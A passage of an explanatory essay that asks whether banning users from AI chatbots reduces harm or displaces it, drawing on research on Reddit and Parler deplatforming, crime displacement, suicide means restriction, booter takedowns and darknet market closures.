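- A share *r* of them return to the same service. Each causes, on average, a fraction *a* of the harm that the average person in the group would have caused without the ban.
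- A share *m* migrate to another service or model and cause a fraction *k*. This can be above 1 if the new model refuses less, or if nobody there notices what they are doing.
- The rest stop.

The harm that remains is *r·a + m·k*. Now suppose that the company leaves the accounts open and watches them instead, and that this prevents a share *v* of the harm. That leaves 1 − *v*, so the ban beats watching only when

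*r·a + m·k* < 1 − *v*

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published these quantities for banned AI users. Suppose 30 percent of banned people return and do 90 percent as much harm as before (*r* = 0.3, *a* = 0.9), while 40 percent move to weaker models and do 60 percent as much (*m* = 0.4, *k* = 0.6). Those who return account for 0.27 of the original harm, and those who move account for 0.24. The total is 0.51, so the ban has cut harm roughly in half.

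If the people who migrate find a model that helps with anything, *k* might be 1.5. The remaining harm would then be 0.87, still slightly better than doing nothing. With the other numbers unchanged, the ban would make things worse overall only if *k* exceeded about 1.8.

A ban compares less favorably with watching users than with doing nothing. If watching prevents 60 percent of the harm (*v* = 0.6), 0.40 remains, which is less than a ban leaves in both cases. The last column of the table shows how much harm watching must prevent to do better than a ban.

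| Invented case | Harm left after a ban | Harm left if watching prevents 60% | Watching wins if it prevents more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models (*k* = 0.6) | 0.51 | 0.40 | 49% |
| More helpful models (*k* = 1.5) | 0.87 | 0.40 | 13% |
| Weaker models, and a referral halves *a* and *k* | 0.255 | 0.40 | 74.5% |
| More helpful models, and a referral halves *a* and *k* | 0.435 | 0.40 | 56.5% |

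Berger's argument, applied to chatbots, is mainly that *a* is well below 1 because coming back is tiring and expensive. Other defenders of bans add that *r* and *m* are small because many people give up, and that *k* is below 1 because the alternatives are worse. Resilient Cyber and Geist claim that *m* and *k* are large. The newsletter's argument also depends on *v* being fairly high, because keeping people visible achieves little if nobody can stop them.

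Taylor, and Owen and Hayes, in effect claim that the company can change these quantities. A police visit or a good counselor can affect what people do on any service or without one, which is why the last two rows reduce both *a* and *k*. People could also get the same help while keeping their accounts, and this could raise *v*, so it would be unfair to compare a ban plus a referral with watching alone, which prevents nothing if the reviewer never acts.

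How much harm a ban prevents depends heavily on which users stop. If ten of 100 banned users would have caused 90 percent of the harm, and those ten carry on elsewhere as before while the other 90 give up, then *m* is only 0.1, but *k* is 9, because each of the ten is nine times as harmful as the group's average. Defenders of bans would be right that most banned users stop, but critics would be right that 90 percent of the harm continues elsewhere.

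The formula also leaves out displacement by method, which would need a separate term. If a tenth of the group stopped using AI but did half the average harm by other means, that term would add 0.05 to the share of harm remaining after the ban.

The formula leaves out complicity because it measures how much harm occurs, not who contributes to it. One way to include complicity is to count harm done with the company's own product as twice as bad. In the weaker-models case, the weighted harm is then 0.78 with a ban and 0.80 with watching, so the ban is slightly better. With *k* at 1.5, watching is still better, at 0.80 compared with 1.14 for the ban. Someone who thinks a company must never knowingly serve a dangerous person won't accept any such weighting, and better data wouldn't change their mind.

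### The factual questions

The rest of the disagreement is mostly about facts:

- How many of the people who stop after a ban were dangerous in the first place? A high quitting rate means little if it comes from people who would never have hurt anyone.
- How much does a ban set back someone who returns? They may lose months of conversation and a good deal of time, or they may be back within minutes and more careful about what they type.
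- Do people who migrate get more dangerous help or less, and is anyone there able to notice them? The answer may differ between a lonely teenager and a team of hackers, and it will change as open-weight models improve.
- If a company leaves the account open, how often does someone step in before the harm occurs, and how much help does the user get from the chatbot in the meantime?
- Does contact with police or a support service make an attack less likely, and does the prospect of it stop other people from confiding in a chatbot at all?

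## What happened after social media bans

Researchers know much less about banned chatbot users than about people affected by social media bans, many of whom reappeared on other public sites, often under the same username. Researchers could therefore track how many quit, how many moved and how they behaved afterward.

Most of this research is about deplatforming, the removal of a person, group or community from a social media platform, and most of it looks at communities. When Reddit closes a subreddit (a forum on one topic), the members usually keep their accounts and can post elsewhere on the site. A banned ChatGPT user loses access to the whole service, so the comparison with AI is loose.

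### People who stayed

In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with over 150,000 subscribers that mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a smaller forum for racist abuse of Black people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues followed 22,211 members of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 members of r/CoonTown in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). They paired each member with a Reddit user who had never posted in that forum but had a similar account age, posting volume and vote score.

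| | Stopped posting on Reddit | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Their matches | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown members | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their matches | 15.7% | 13.4% |

A raw count of departures can overstate a ban's effect. About a fifth of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting after the ban, but judging by the matched users, about half of those would probably have stopped anyway.

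To see whether the people who stayed changed their language, the researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. Before the ban, r/fatpeoplehate's members used about 13 more hate words per 10,000 words than the matched users did. Afterward they used about 1 more, so the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of 12. If a news story had made everyone on Reddit ruder that summer, both groups would have changed and the subtraction would have removed the story's effect. The method gives a wrong answer if the two groups' language was already changing in different directions before the ban.

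For r/CoonTown's members, the gap in hate-word use fell from about 40 words per 10,000 to 8. These drops are large, but they were measured with a list of 41 hate words distinctive of the two closed forums. People who lose a forum where certain slang is common may use less of it without changing their opinions, and the list would miss any new code words. With a longer list that the researchers had not filtered by hand, the r/CoonTown gap shrank by 59 percent instead of 81.

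The members could also have spread their abuse to other parts of Reddit. Former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other subreddits, and former r/CoonTown members did so in 275. There were too few similar subreddits to form a comparison group, so the researchers used an interrupted time series. This method extends the trend from before an event to estimate what would have happened without it, then compares that estimate with the actual figures. It can't separate the effect of the event from that of anything else that happened at the same time. Hate speech in the receiving subreddits did not change significantly. Members also set up replacement forums such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

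Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban worked for Reddit, while warning that it may have moved the behavior to other sites.

Reddit acted on a much larger scale on June 29, 2020, when it closed about 2,000 subreddits in what became known as the Great Ban. In *The Great Ban* (2024), Cima, Trujillo and colleagues compared the behavior of nearly 17,000 regular members of 15 popular subreddits among the closed subreddits before and after the ban. Using software that scores each comment from 0 to 1 for rudeness and abuse, they found that toxicity fell by 6.6 percent among those who stayed on Reddit. A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), added a comparison group from three big general subreddits and estimated a smaller drop of 4.1 percent.

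In the seven months after the ban, 15.6 percent of the regulars posted nothing on Reddit, compared with about 2 percent of the comparison group. Those who left had been more toxic on average than those who stayed (0.167 against 0.147), so Reddit lost some of its more hostile users. Whether anyone else benefited depends on where those users went, which this data can't show.

Some users also became much more toxic, even though the average fell slightly. About 5 percent of those who stayed, or roughly 700 people, raised their toxicity score by more than 0.1, which is over 70 percent of the average score before the ban. Scores changed by more than 0.25 in either direction for around 0.2 percent of users in the comparison subreddits, but for almost 6 percent in one of the closed forums. Cima and colleagues interpret the increases as resentment at the ban. Scores can vary widely for people who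 comment rarely, but the pattern held when they looked only at people who posted steadily.

Most of these resentful users did not post more than before, and other Reddit users did not reward them with votes, which limits the damage they could do on Reddit. A reaction like theirs could matter more outside a discussion forum, because someone planning violence doesn't need to post often or be popular.

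### People who left

Reddit acted against r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and their own looks for their loneliness. Both communities moved to websites that their moderators had ready or quickly built. For *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one trend line to the period before the move and another to the period after, then measured the jump between the two lines, much as in an interrupted time series.

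| Change at the move, relative to the average before it | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New members per day | −30% | −150% |
| Active users per day | −65% | −116% |
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Daily posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

Falls of more than 100 percent are possible here because the researchers measured the shortfall against r/Incels' projected level, then expressed it as a percentage of the forum's earlier average. The forum had been growing quickly, so that average was lower than the projection.

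Both communities shrank, but the average remaining member posted more. The ban may have made people more active, or less committed members may simply not have moved. To find out which, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, finding 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move they typically posted less, by about 43 percent for r/The_Donald and 31 percent for r/Incels. The most active 25 percent posted about a quarter as much as before. Some of this decline would have happened without a ban, because people selected during a period of high activity tend to be less active afterward. Even so, there is little evidence that moving made the most committed members more active.

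Among users who migrated from r/The_Donald, the share of toxic posts rose by about a third. They also wrote "we" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. Toxicity among users who migrated from r/Incels did not change significantly, although they used about 10 percent more hostile words.

Tracking the same people was important here because a community can become more extreme on average without any of its members changing. For example, a forum might have 900 casual members, 5 percent of whose posts are toxic, and 100 devotees, 30 percent of whose posts are toxic. If everyone posts equally often, 7.5 percent of all posts are toxic. If a ban then drives away 90 percent of the casual members and half of the devotees, the toxic share rises to about 14 percent, even though nobody has changed and the number of toxic posts has fallen by about three quarters. At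 r/The_Donald, the casual members seem to have dropped out and some of the others seem to have become more extreme.

The total amount of abuse probably still fell. Right after r/The_Donald moved, there were 55 percent fewer posts, while the toxic share of posts about the forum's usual targets was 42 percent higher. If the same share of posts had mentioned those targets as before, the number of toxic posts about them would have fallen by roughly a third. They were mentioned less often, so the true fall was probably larger. This is an improvement if harm depends on how much abuse people post, but it may not be if harm depends on how far the most extreme members are willing to go. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether such a trade-off is worth making.

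The number of people who follow a banned community to a new site varies greatly. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in 2018. Many members of both went to Voat, a Reddit lookalike with almost no moderation. The paper estimated the numbers from the surge of new Voat accounts after each ban and from matching usernames. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others by subtraction.

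| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate (70,739 members) | r/GreatAwakening (24,569 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 30% |
| Used both Reddit and Voat | about 15% | about 30% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | about 16% | about 20% |

Monti and colleagues suggest that QAnon was part of its followers' identity, while mocking fat people was more of a pastime. The QAnon migrants rebuilt about 17 percent of their old social network on Voat, compared with under 10 percent for the group that mocked fat people. Both groups generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but among the QAnon members who had left Reddit altogether, the most active 1 percent posted more. The share of migrants' comments that were toxic rose from 28 to 36 percent in the QAnon group and from 25 to 35 percent in the other.

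The destination, Voat, had also changed between the two bans. It was tiny in 2015, but by 2018 it already had several QAnon forums. Having a better alternative in 2018 may explain some of the contrast that Monti and colleagues attribute to the conspiracy mindset.

### People the bans never targeted

On these estimates, about 30 percent of the QAnon members used both sites, and people like them can bring habits from the new site back to the old one. In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) studied 1,478 people who posted both on Reddit and on a breakaway site after Reddit acted against r/The_Donald, r/Incels or r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender people. They matched each person with a similar member of the same forum who stayed only on Reddit, then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed from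 the 18 weeks before the ban to the 18 weeks after.

People who used both Reddit and the other site became more toxic on Reddit than the users they were matched with did, by a net 20 percent for r/Incels, 23 percent for r/The_Donald and 41 percent for r/GenderCritical. They also spent more of their time in subreddits similar to the banned one. The effect grew over time and was larger for people who wrote more on the other site.

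Russo and colleagues conclude that the breakaway sites made people more hostile. Another explanation is that the members most angered by the ban were the most likely to join those sites, and would have grown more hostile anyway. Comparing members who behaved similarly before the ban can't rule this out, because the anger came afterward.

Russo and colleagues also found that toxicity rose among the Reddit-only users in their sample, which seems to contradict the small fall that Cima and colleagues measured. However, the two studies used different samples and dates. More than half of Cima's regulars came from r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum that Russo's team did not study. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting there in February 2020 and formally banned the forum in June. Russo's team uses February as the start of the ban and Cima's team uses June, so any anger that the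 February restriction caused falls into Cima's "before" period and makes the later change look milder.

Migration can also affect the people who were already at the destination. Voat had forums for gaming, technology and funny pictures whose users had no connection with the bans. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) tracked six of these forums from Voat's start in 2013 to its closure in December 2020. Their average toxicity score rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 in mid-2018, while the matching subreddits stayed roughly level. The gap was biggest in the humor forum, whose average score over the period was 1.8 times that of its Reddit counterpart, but the technology forum was no more toxic than Reddit's.

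Few of the newcomers became prominent. In most months, fewer than 5 percent had as many connections as the best-connected established members. They mostly talked to one another, and they changed the tone because there were so many of them. After the QAnon ban of 2018, new arrivals mixed more with existing users, but by then the harsher tone was normal and many existing users had arrived after an earlier ban. Tomašević and colleagues suggest that a site in Voat's position should limit how much new accounts can post in the weeks after a big ban elsewhere, because removing a few ringleaders would leave most of the problem in place.

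The researchers call their results descriptive, which is appropriate because they could not identify who had come from Reddit and counted everyone who first appeared after a ban as a newcomer. Voat's lack of moderation might have raised toxicity even if no one had come from Reddit. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examines what Voat users wrote about Reddit's bans and about moving. It can show that people talked about migrating, but it also cannot identify who actually moved.

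### Bans on individuals, and their audiences

Bans on individual people are closer to what AI companies do. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) uses 15 million Gettr posts and 12 million tweets to examine moves from Twitter to Gettr, a smaller rival. People banned from Twitter posted much the same things on Gettr as people who still used both sites, but they were more likely to keep using Gettr. Being unable to return to Twitter may have given them more reason to stay.

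It is less clear whether users who move to other sites become more extreme. Cima and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that politically polarized users were less toxic on Gettr, probably because they met fewer opponents to argue with there. But banned Twitter users who moved to Gab, another lightly moderated site, became more active and more toxic, according to studies reviewed in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024).

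That paper's own study covers 165 bans of 101 politicians, broadcasters and other well-known people. It uses Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure public interest in them. These measures capture interest even after a person moves to another platform. The comparison group consisted of influencers whom platforms banned later. Twelve months after a ban, attention was 63 percent lower on Google (margin of error 46 to 75 percent) and 43 percent lower on Wikipedia (24 to 57 percent) than it would otherwise have been. Both temporary and permanent bans reduced attention.

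Platforms often ban people in the middle of a scandal, when searches for them are unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The comparison with influencers who had not yet been banned controls for general trends in public interest but may not fully remove this effect. Still, the scandal's fading seems unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six occasions on which Facebook removed the known members of a banned hate organization all at once. The study tracked the organization's audience, meaning users who had engaged with it but kept their accounts. On average, these users then saw and posted less hateful content and interacted less with one another. Those closest to the removed members reacted angrily at first, but in the long run they too engaged less with hateful material.

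Thomas and Wahedi's study provides some of the most encouraging evidence for bans, but it covers only behavior on Facebook. They could not see whether the organizations or their followers carried on elsewhere. The results also don't cover the removed members, who would be the counterpart of a banned chatbot user.

### Shutting down whole sites

If banned people gather on a lightly moderated site, the obvious next step is to shut it down. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, and the site went offline for several weeks.

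*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023) used data from Nielsen, which records what panels of Americans do on their computers and phones. The data included reading and watching, which studies of posts miss. After losing Parler, its users spent more time on other fringe sites, and their total activity on fringe sites did not fall significantly. The increase elsewhere almost exactly offset the drop in Parler use, according to a summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*.

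This is the clearest case of displacement in the social media research. It happened during exceptional political unrest, when Parler's users had plenty to read about and could move to several similar sites, such as Gab and Rumble.

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organize harassment campaigns, fared worse than Parler's users did. In August 2022, a member falsely told Canadian police that a transgender activist had committed murders, a tactic called swatting that brings armed officers to the victim's door. She then campaigned for technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, dropped it on September 3, and several other firms followed. The forum was completely offline for a week in September and another in October.

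Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) had been collecting the forum's posts for years, so *No Easy Way Out* follows the whole episode. Some members moved to the messaging app Telegram during the outages. The forum's owner kept backups and found new suppliers, and users returned once the campaigners lost interest. Even so, posts, active users and visits all ended up at about half their previous levels. Roughly 87 percent of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. The publicity also drew many newcomers, who became increasingly toxic in their first few weeks.

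The data end in December 2022, about two months after the forum's second recovery, so they don't show whether the reduction lasted. Vu and colleagues doubt that such campaigns can succeed while the people who run a site remain free and willing to rebuild it. *Bad Gateway*, a report on four American extremist websites, is more hopeful. According to VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, it concluded that cutting off a site's suppliers can reduce the site's popularity, especially when they act without warning. Site operators then have less time to prepare a replacement, whereas r/The_Donald's moderators had set up a backup site months before they needed it.

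### Why the findings seem to conflict

Many of these disagreements arise because the teams measured different things in different people. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that hate speech fell steeply among people who stayed on Reddit, while Monti and colleagues found that toxicity rose among people who went to Voat. Both studies included the forum r/fatpeoplehate. Both findings can be right, and the same person might even have behaved better on Reddit and worse on Voat in the same week, since the rules and the other users were different.

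A ban can also appear to succeed on one measure and fail on another. Thedonald.win had fewer users and posts than r/The_Donald, but its members used more toxic language. Counting posts also misses people who only read. This may partly explain why the Parler study, which tracked reading, found no overall reduction, while most studies of posting did.

A ban's effect also depends on the alternatives available to users. Parler's users could switch to a similar site within minutes, whereas members of r/fatpeoplehate in 2015 had only a small site that crashed under the influx. A ban that worked when the alternatives were poor might achieve much less a few years later.

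None of these teams could assign bans at random. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that most research on moderation studies events after they happened, and platforms tend to act at turbulent moments. The Great Ban came during the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd, both of which could have changed how people wrote. Username matching adds another bias because it misses people who changed names when they moved, and people with something to hide have the most reason to do that.

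Despite these differences, a community that has to move usually gets smaller, and it loses casual members much faster than committed ones. Reactions also vary so much between people that the average is a poor guide to the few who react worst. Bans therefore seem better at keeping a movement from growing than at changing the minds of its core members. That makes them useful against propaganda, which needs an audience, but less useful against an individual who can do harm without one.

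The studies count posts, hostile words, searches and visits, but none measures harm offline. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call the link between such signals and real-world harm "still fuzzy". At Kiwi Farms, a single false report was enough to send armed police to a woman's home. Posts on the forum fell by half, but that doesn't show whether its members made fewer false reports afterward.

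## Closer comparisons: removing tools, means and criminal markets

Members of a forum that Reddit closed lost an audience and a community, whereas someone banned by OpenAI loses a private tool and sometimes a confidant. The social media findings therefore apply only partly to AI bans. Some of the differences could make an AI ban more effective than a forum closure, and others could make it less effective.

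Some differences between AI bans and bans on online communities suggest that AI bans work less well. Someone banned from ChatGPT doesn't have to rebuild a network, as a community that moves does, and can switch chatbots in minutes without anyone else's agreement. Banned users also lose less. A malware writer has no following to lose, and even a propaganda team, which needs an audience, finds it on social media.

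Other differences favor AI bans. Communities such as r/The_Donald help their members regroup, but a lone chatbot user has to find the next service without that help and may be too ashamed to ask anyone. A chatbot can also contribute more directly to harm than an audience does. An amateur who can't program may be unable to finish his malware without a chatbot, whereas a racist can still write racist posts after losing his forum.

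Whether a ban reduces harm or moves it elsewhere probably depends on the user, and research on forums can't settle the question. Three other lines of research offer closer comparisons to AI bans because each involves removing an opportunity, a means or a supplier. The researchers also counted burglaries, deaths and cyberattacks, which are closer than hostile words to the harm that matters.

### Crime that stayed prevented

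The best-known review of crime displacement, by the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), covers measures that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, such as better locks. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 102 of more than 200 evaluations tested for displacement or a diffusion of benefits (a drop in crime beyond the measure's target), and those 102 contained 574 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and a diffusion of benefits in 27 percent.

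Guerette and Bowers had the data to compare displaced crime with prevented crime in only 13 of the evaluations. Where displacement occurred in these cases, it was partial, so the measure still reduced crime overall.

The percentages are rough because many evaluators used designs too weak to distinguish displacement from an ordinary rise in crime, and a few reported displacement without giving any data. Most also looked only at the surrounding streets. Evaluators found displacement by place in 23 percent of their checks for it, by time in 36 percent and by target in 33 percent. They rarely checked for the last two, and may have done so mainly where they already suspected displacement, which would inflate those figures. Even so, the low overall rate comes mostly from checks for displacement by place, the easiest kind to check.

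Later reviewers reached similar conclusions about policing. A pooled analysis of 16 evaluations of patrols, crackdowns and similar operations found that benefits were at least as likely to spread to nearby streets as crime was to move there. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) examined 43 studies of measures covering larger areas and found displacement uncommon there too.

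Interviews with offenders help explain why. In the 1980s, the researchers Bennett and Wright asked burglars what they did after something thwarted them. Only 43 percent said they would look for another target. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. Offenders also tend to work in areas they know, and working on an unfamiliar street takes more effort and carries more risk. After a police crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes said they had stopped working because the next suitable area was too far away.

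Distance does much less to stop people from switching between chatbots. A rival service looks almost the same, and the user can reach it without travelling. The crime reviews are therefore reassuring about AI bans only to the extent that the next service is worse, more expensive or hard to find. The reviews also concern places more than people. A new lock stops anyone who tries the door, including many who were barely tempted, while a ban applies to someone who has already done something alarming.

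### Taking away the means of suicide

Death records cover every method of suicide, so researchers can see whether people prevented from using one method turned to another. Most crime research lacks this advantage.

The most famous case began in Britain in the 1960s, as suppliers gradually replaced the poisonous coal gas used in homes with a safer gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by gas fell markedly in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that the national suicide rate fell by about 30 percent, with no compensating rise in suicides by other methods.

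Kreitman found that suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly so in some groups. In England and Wales, the switch to other methods was clearest among women and younger men, according to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*. Several other countries made the same change to their gas supply. Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, found that gas suicides fell in all 13 countries with usable figures (counting the nations of the United Kingdom separately). Suicides by other methods rose by 25 to 66 percent in eight of these countries, fell in two and did not change in three.

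Some of the British rise may have been unrelated to gas. Unemployment was also rising, and Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that it correlated closely with suicides by other methods (+0.88 between 1955 and 1980). Two figures that rise over the same decades will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the correlation doesn't rule out switching.

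Removing one method of suicide can save many lives even if deaths by other methods rise. Suppose one method accounts for 40 of every 100 suicides and then disappears, while deaths by all other methods rise from 60 to 72. If switching explains the whole increase, 12 of the 40 people died by another method and 28 deaths were prevented. Britain's experience was probably closer to this than to either full displacement or none.

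Suicide barriers on bridges test whether people blocked at one site go to another. In the Australian state of Victoria, a single bridge had accounted for about 40 percent of suicides by jumping. After workers finished a barrier there in 2011, no more occurred at that bridge. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, estimate that such suicides then fell by 65 percent across the state. They also fell at other bridges, where displacement would have raised them. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that, once the barrier blocked the best-known site, people may have talked less about this way of dying and so thought of it less often.

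The study did not examine whether people switched to other methods. The state's total suicide rate showed no detectable change, but that is weak evidence of switching. Jumping had accounted for less than 5 percent of suicides, so even if nobody switched, the total would have fallen by only about 3 percent, too little for the study to detect.

Other barriers have had less clear-cut results. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, summarize 20 systematic reviews. One found that suicides fell by 86 percent at protected sites and rose by 44 percent at nearby ones, a net decrease. Another found no significant increase elsewhere. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and many of the reviews of barriers relied on the same few sites.

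People may not switch to another method partly because a suicidal crisis often passes. In 1978 Richard Seiden, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, followed up 515 people whom police had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of causes other than suicide, according to the student newspaper Paper Tiger's *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Deterrent Nets Offer a ‘Second Chance’*.

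If some violent intentions pass in the same way, interrupting them could prevent harm even when substitutes are readily available. But the people Seiden followed had met an officer face to face, and some may have received treatment afterward, whereas a banned chatbot user gets an email. Seiden's findings therefore support a ban that puts the user in contact with another person more than a ban alone.

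The gas change is also a poor model for an account ban because it reached every home, and no household could order the old gas from a competitor. A ban is more like a barrier on one bridge when other bridges have none. The Victorian result shows that people don't always go to another bridge. The particular bridge may have mattered to them, since before the barrier they had typically traveled much farther to reach it than others traveled to reach different bridges. Someone who has confided in one chatbot for months might be similarly attached to it, but a person who wants a piece of code has no reason to be.

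### Closing attack-for-hire sites

A booter is a website that rents out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic until it drops offline. Prices start at a few dollars a month, customers need little skill, and police believe many of them are minors. Some customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like a chatbot, a booter is a tool that people can use alone, without followers, so booter takedowns are one of the closer comparisons to an AI ban.

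On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of all those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effects using visits to the seized addresses, four sets of attack records and users' online discussions. Its research team overlaps with that of the Kiwi Farms study.

Twenty-five of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours and mostly under very similar names, but they drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about six weeks. In May 2023 the authorities seized 11 booters, including nine already seized the previous December. All 11 came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks did not clearly fall.

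The December figures may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. An earlier operation in December 2018 had also reduced attacks for only a few weeks. One of the services seized then had registered a spare web address in advance and was among the world's million most popular websites within three days, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

Visits stayed low after the takedown, but attacks recovered. The takedown may have driven off casual customers who launched few attacks, while heavier users found other suppliers. The two biggest booters, which by their own count carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both operations. They did not take over the seized sites' business, and small new booters accounted for much of the recovery.

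About three quarters of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter visited only one. Many customers may not have known of another, although some may have gone straight to one that was still running. A banned chatbot user is less likely to be stuck, because the leading alternatives are well known. Services that knowingly help criminals are harder to find, so a ban could hinder an amateur more if all the mainstream chatbots refuse the same request.

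In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), Vu's team argues that it would be a success in itself if takedowns turned booters from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. One reason to agree is that many booter operators started as customers. A teenager who loses interest after a takedown is one fewer potential operator, even if the number of attacks that month stays the same.

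### Closing darknet markets

Darknet markets are hidden websites where people trade drugs and other illegal goods, usually for Bitcoin. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) used payment records to study 24 closures, some by police and others by owners, many of whom stole their customers' money. Total trade across all the markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases.

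Most regular users moved quickly. Five days after a market closed, the number of returning users trading elsewhere had reached 85 percent of the level the researchers would have expected had the market stayed open. About two thirds of those who moved chose the same destination, usually the biggest market left. When AlphaBay closed in July 2017, for example, trade on Hansa, a smaller rival, more than doubled the following week, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

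The users who dropped out had traded an average of $476 each on the closed market, compared with $2,725 for those who moved. At those rates, a market could lose half its users but only about 15 percent of its trade. AI bans may likewise drive off mainly the least active users.

Research on Operation Onymous, a police action in November 2014, seems at first to contradict this. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, studied five large markets, three of which police seized. Only 6 percent of the sellers who had worked solely on the seized markets appeared on the two surviving markets within four weeks, and 8 percent within twelve. The number of sellers and sales also dipped on the surviving markets, an effect known as diffusion of benefits.

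The number of active sellers had almost recovered within a month, and after two months sales were about twice as high as before the operation. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* reports the same pattern across a wider set of 39 markets, with a sudden loss of 627 sellers after Onymous followed by growth at the old rate.

The two accounts differ partly because the researchers tracked people differently. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed sellers by username, so anyone who came back under an unrelated name looked like someone who had quit. *Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) found that many sellers changed names this way after police closed Hansa, giving up the reputations they had built. ElBahrawy and colleagues followed payments, which don't depend on usernames, and included buyers as well as sellers. An AI company that counts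 only the returning users it recognizes would underestimate displacement for the same reason the Onymous study probably did.

### What predicts displacement

Displacement was small when people acted on a passing intention or when the alternative took real effort. Both applied to the burglars who went home and the prostitutes who found the next area too far away. Displacement was large among people who made money from the activity and already knew where else to go. The heaviest darknet traders, for example, had a strong incentive to move and could do so within days.

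The effect lasted longer when nobody could profit by replacing what had been removed. Nobody had a business reason to bring back poisonous gas or tear down a barrier, but closing a booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks) left paying customers for the next one. Account bans also leave demand behind, and other companies can serve the banned users if they want to.

Nobody has tested these conditions on banned AI users. The table gives the displacement we would expect under them, as a share of the harm rather than of the users.

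| Banned user | Closest comparison | Expected displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who types threats during a crisis | A person stopped at a bridge | Small if the crisis passes |
| Someone with a settled plan for violence | No close match | Uncertain, but switching chatbots is a minor obstacle compared with the rest of the plan |
| Someone seeking sexual images of children | A regular darknet buyer | Large, because the demand persists and many already have other sources |
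| A teenager trying out a cyberattack | A casual booter customer | Small to moderate |
| A fraud or malware group | A darknet seller | Large, unless returning costs more than the group earns |
| A government propaganda team | A booter operator with a spare address | Large, because the assignment and the salary continue |
| A curious person asking about poisons | A person who was barely tempted | Almost none, because there was little harm to prevent |
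| A trained scientist with a dangerous project | A skilled offender with other methods | Large, though the work may go more slowly |

A reviewer reading a violent conversation in a company's logs may not be able to tell whether the user is in crisis, has a settled plan, is a bored teenager or belongs to a fraud ring.

A user's behavior after a ban reveals more. Someone who borrows a phone number to get back into ChatGPT is probably not acting on a passing impulse, and the effort suggests he is among the users whose harm is most likely to move elsewhere. If OpenAI had connected the Tumbler Ridge attacker's two accounts, the second would have been a stronger warning than many of the messages in the first.

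## Returning under a new account

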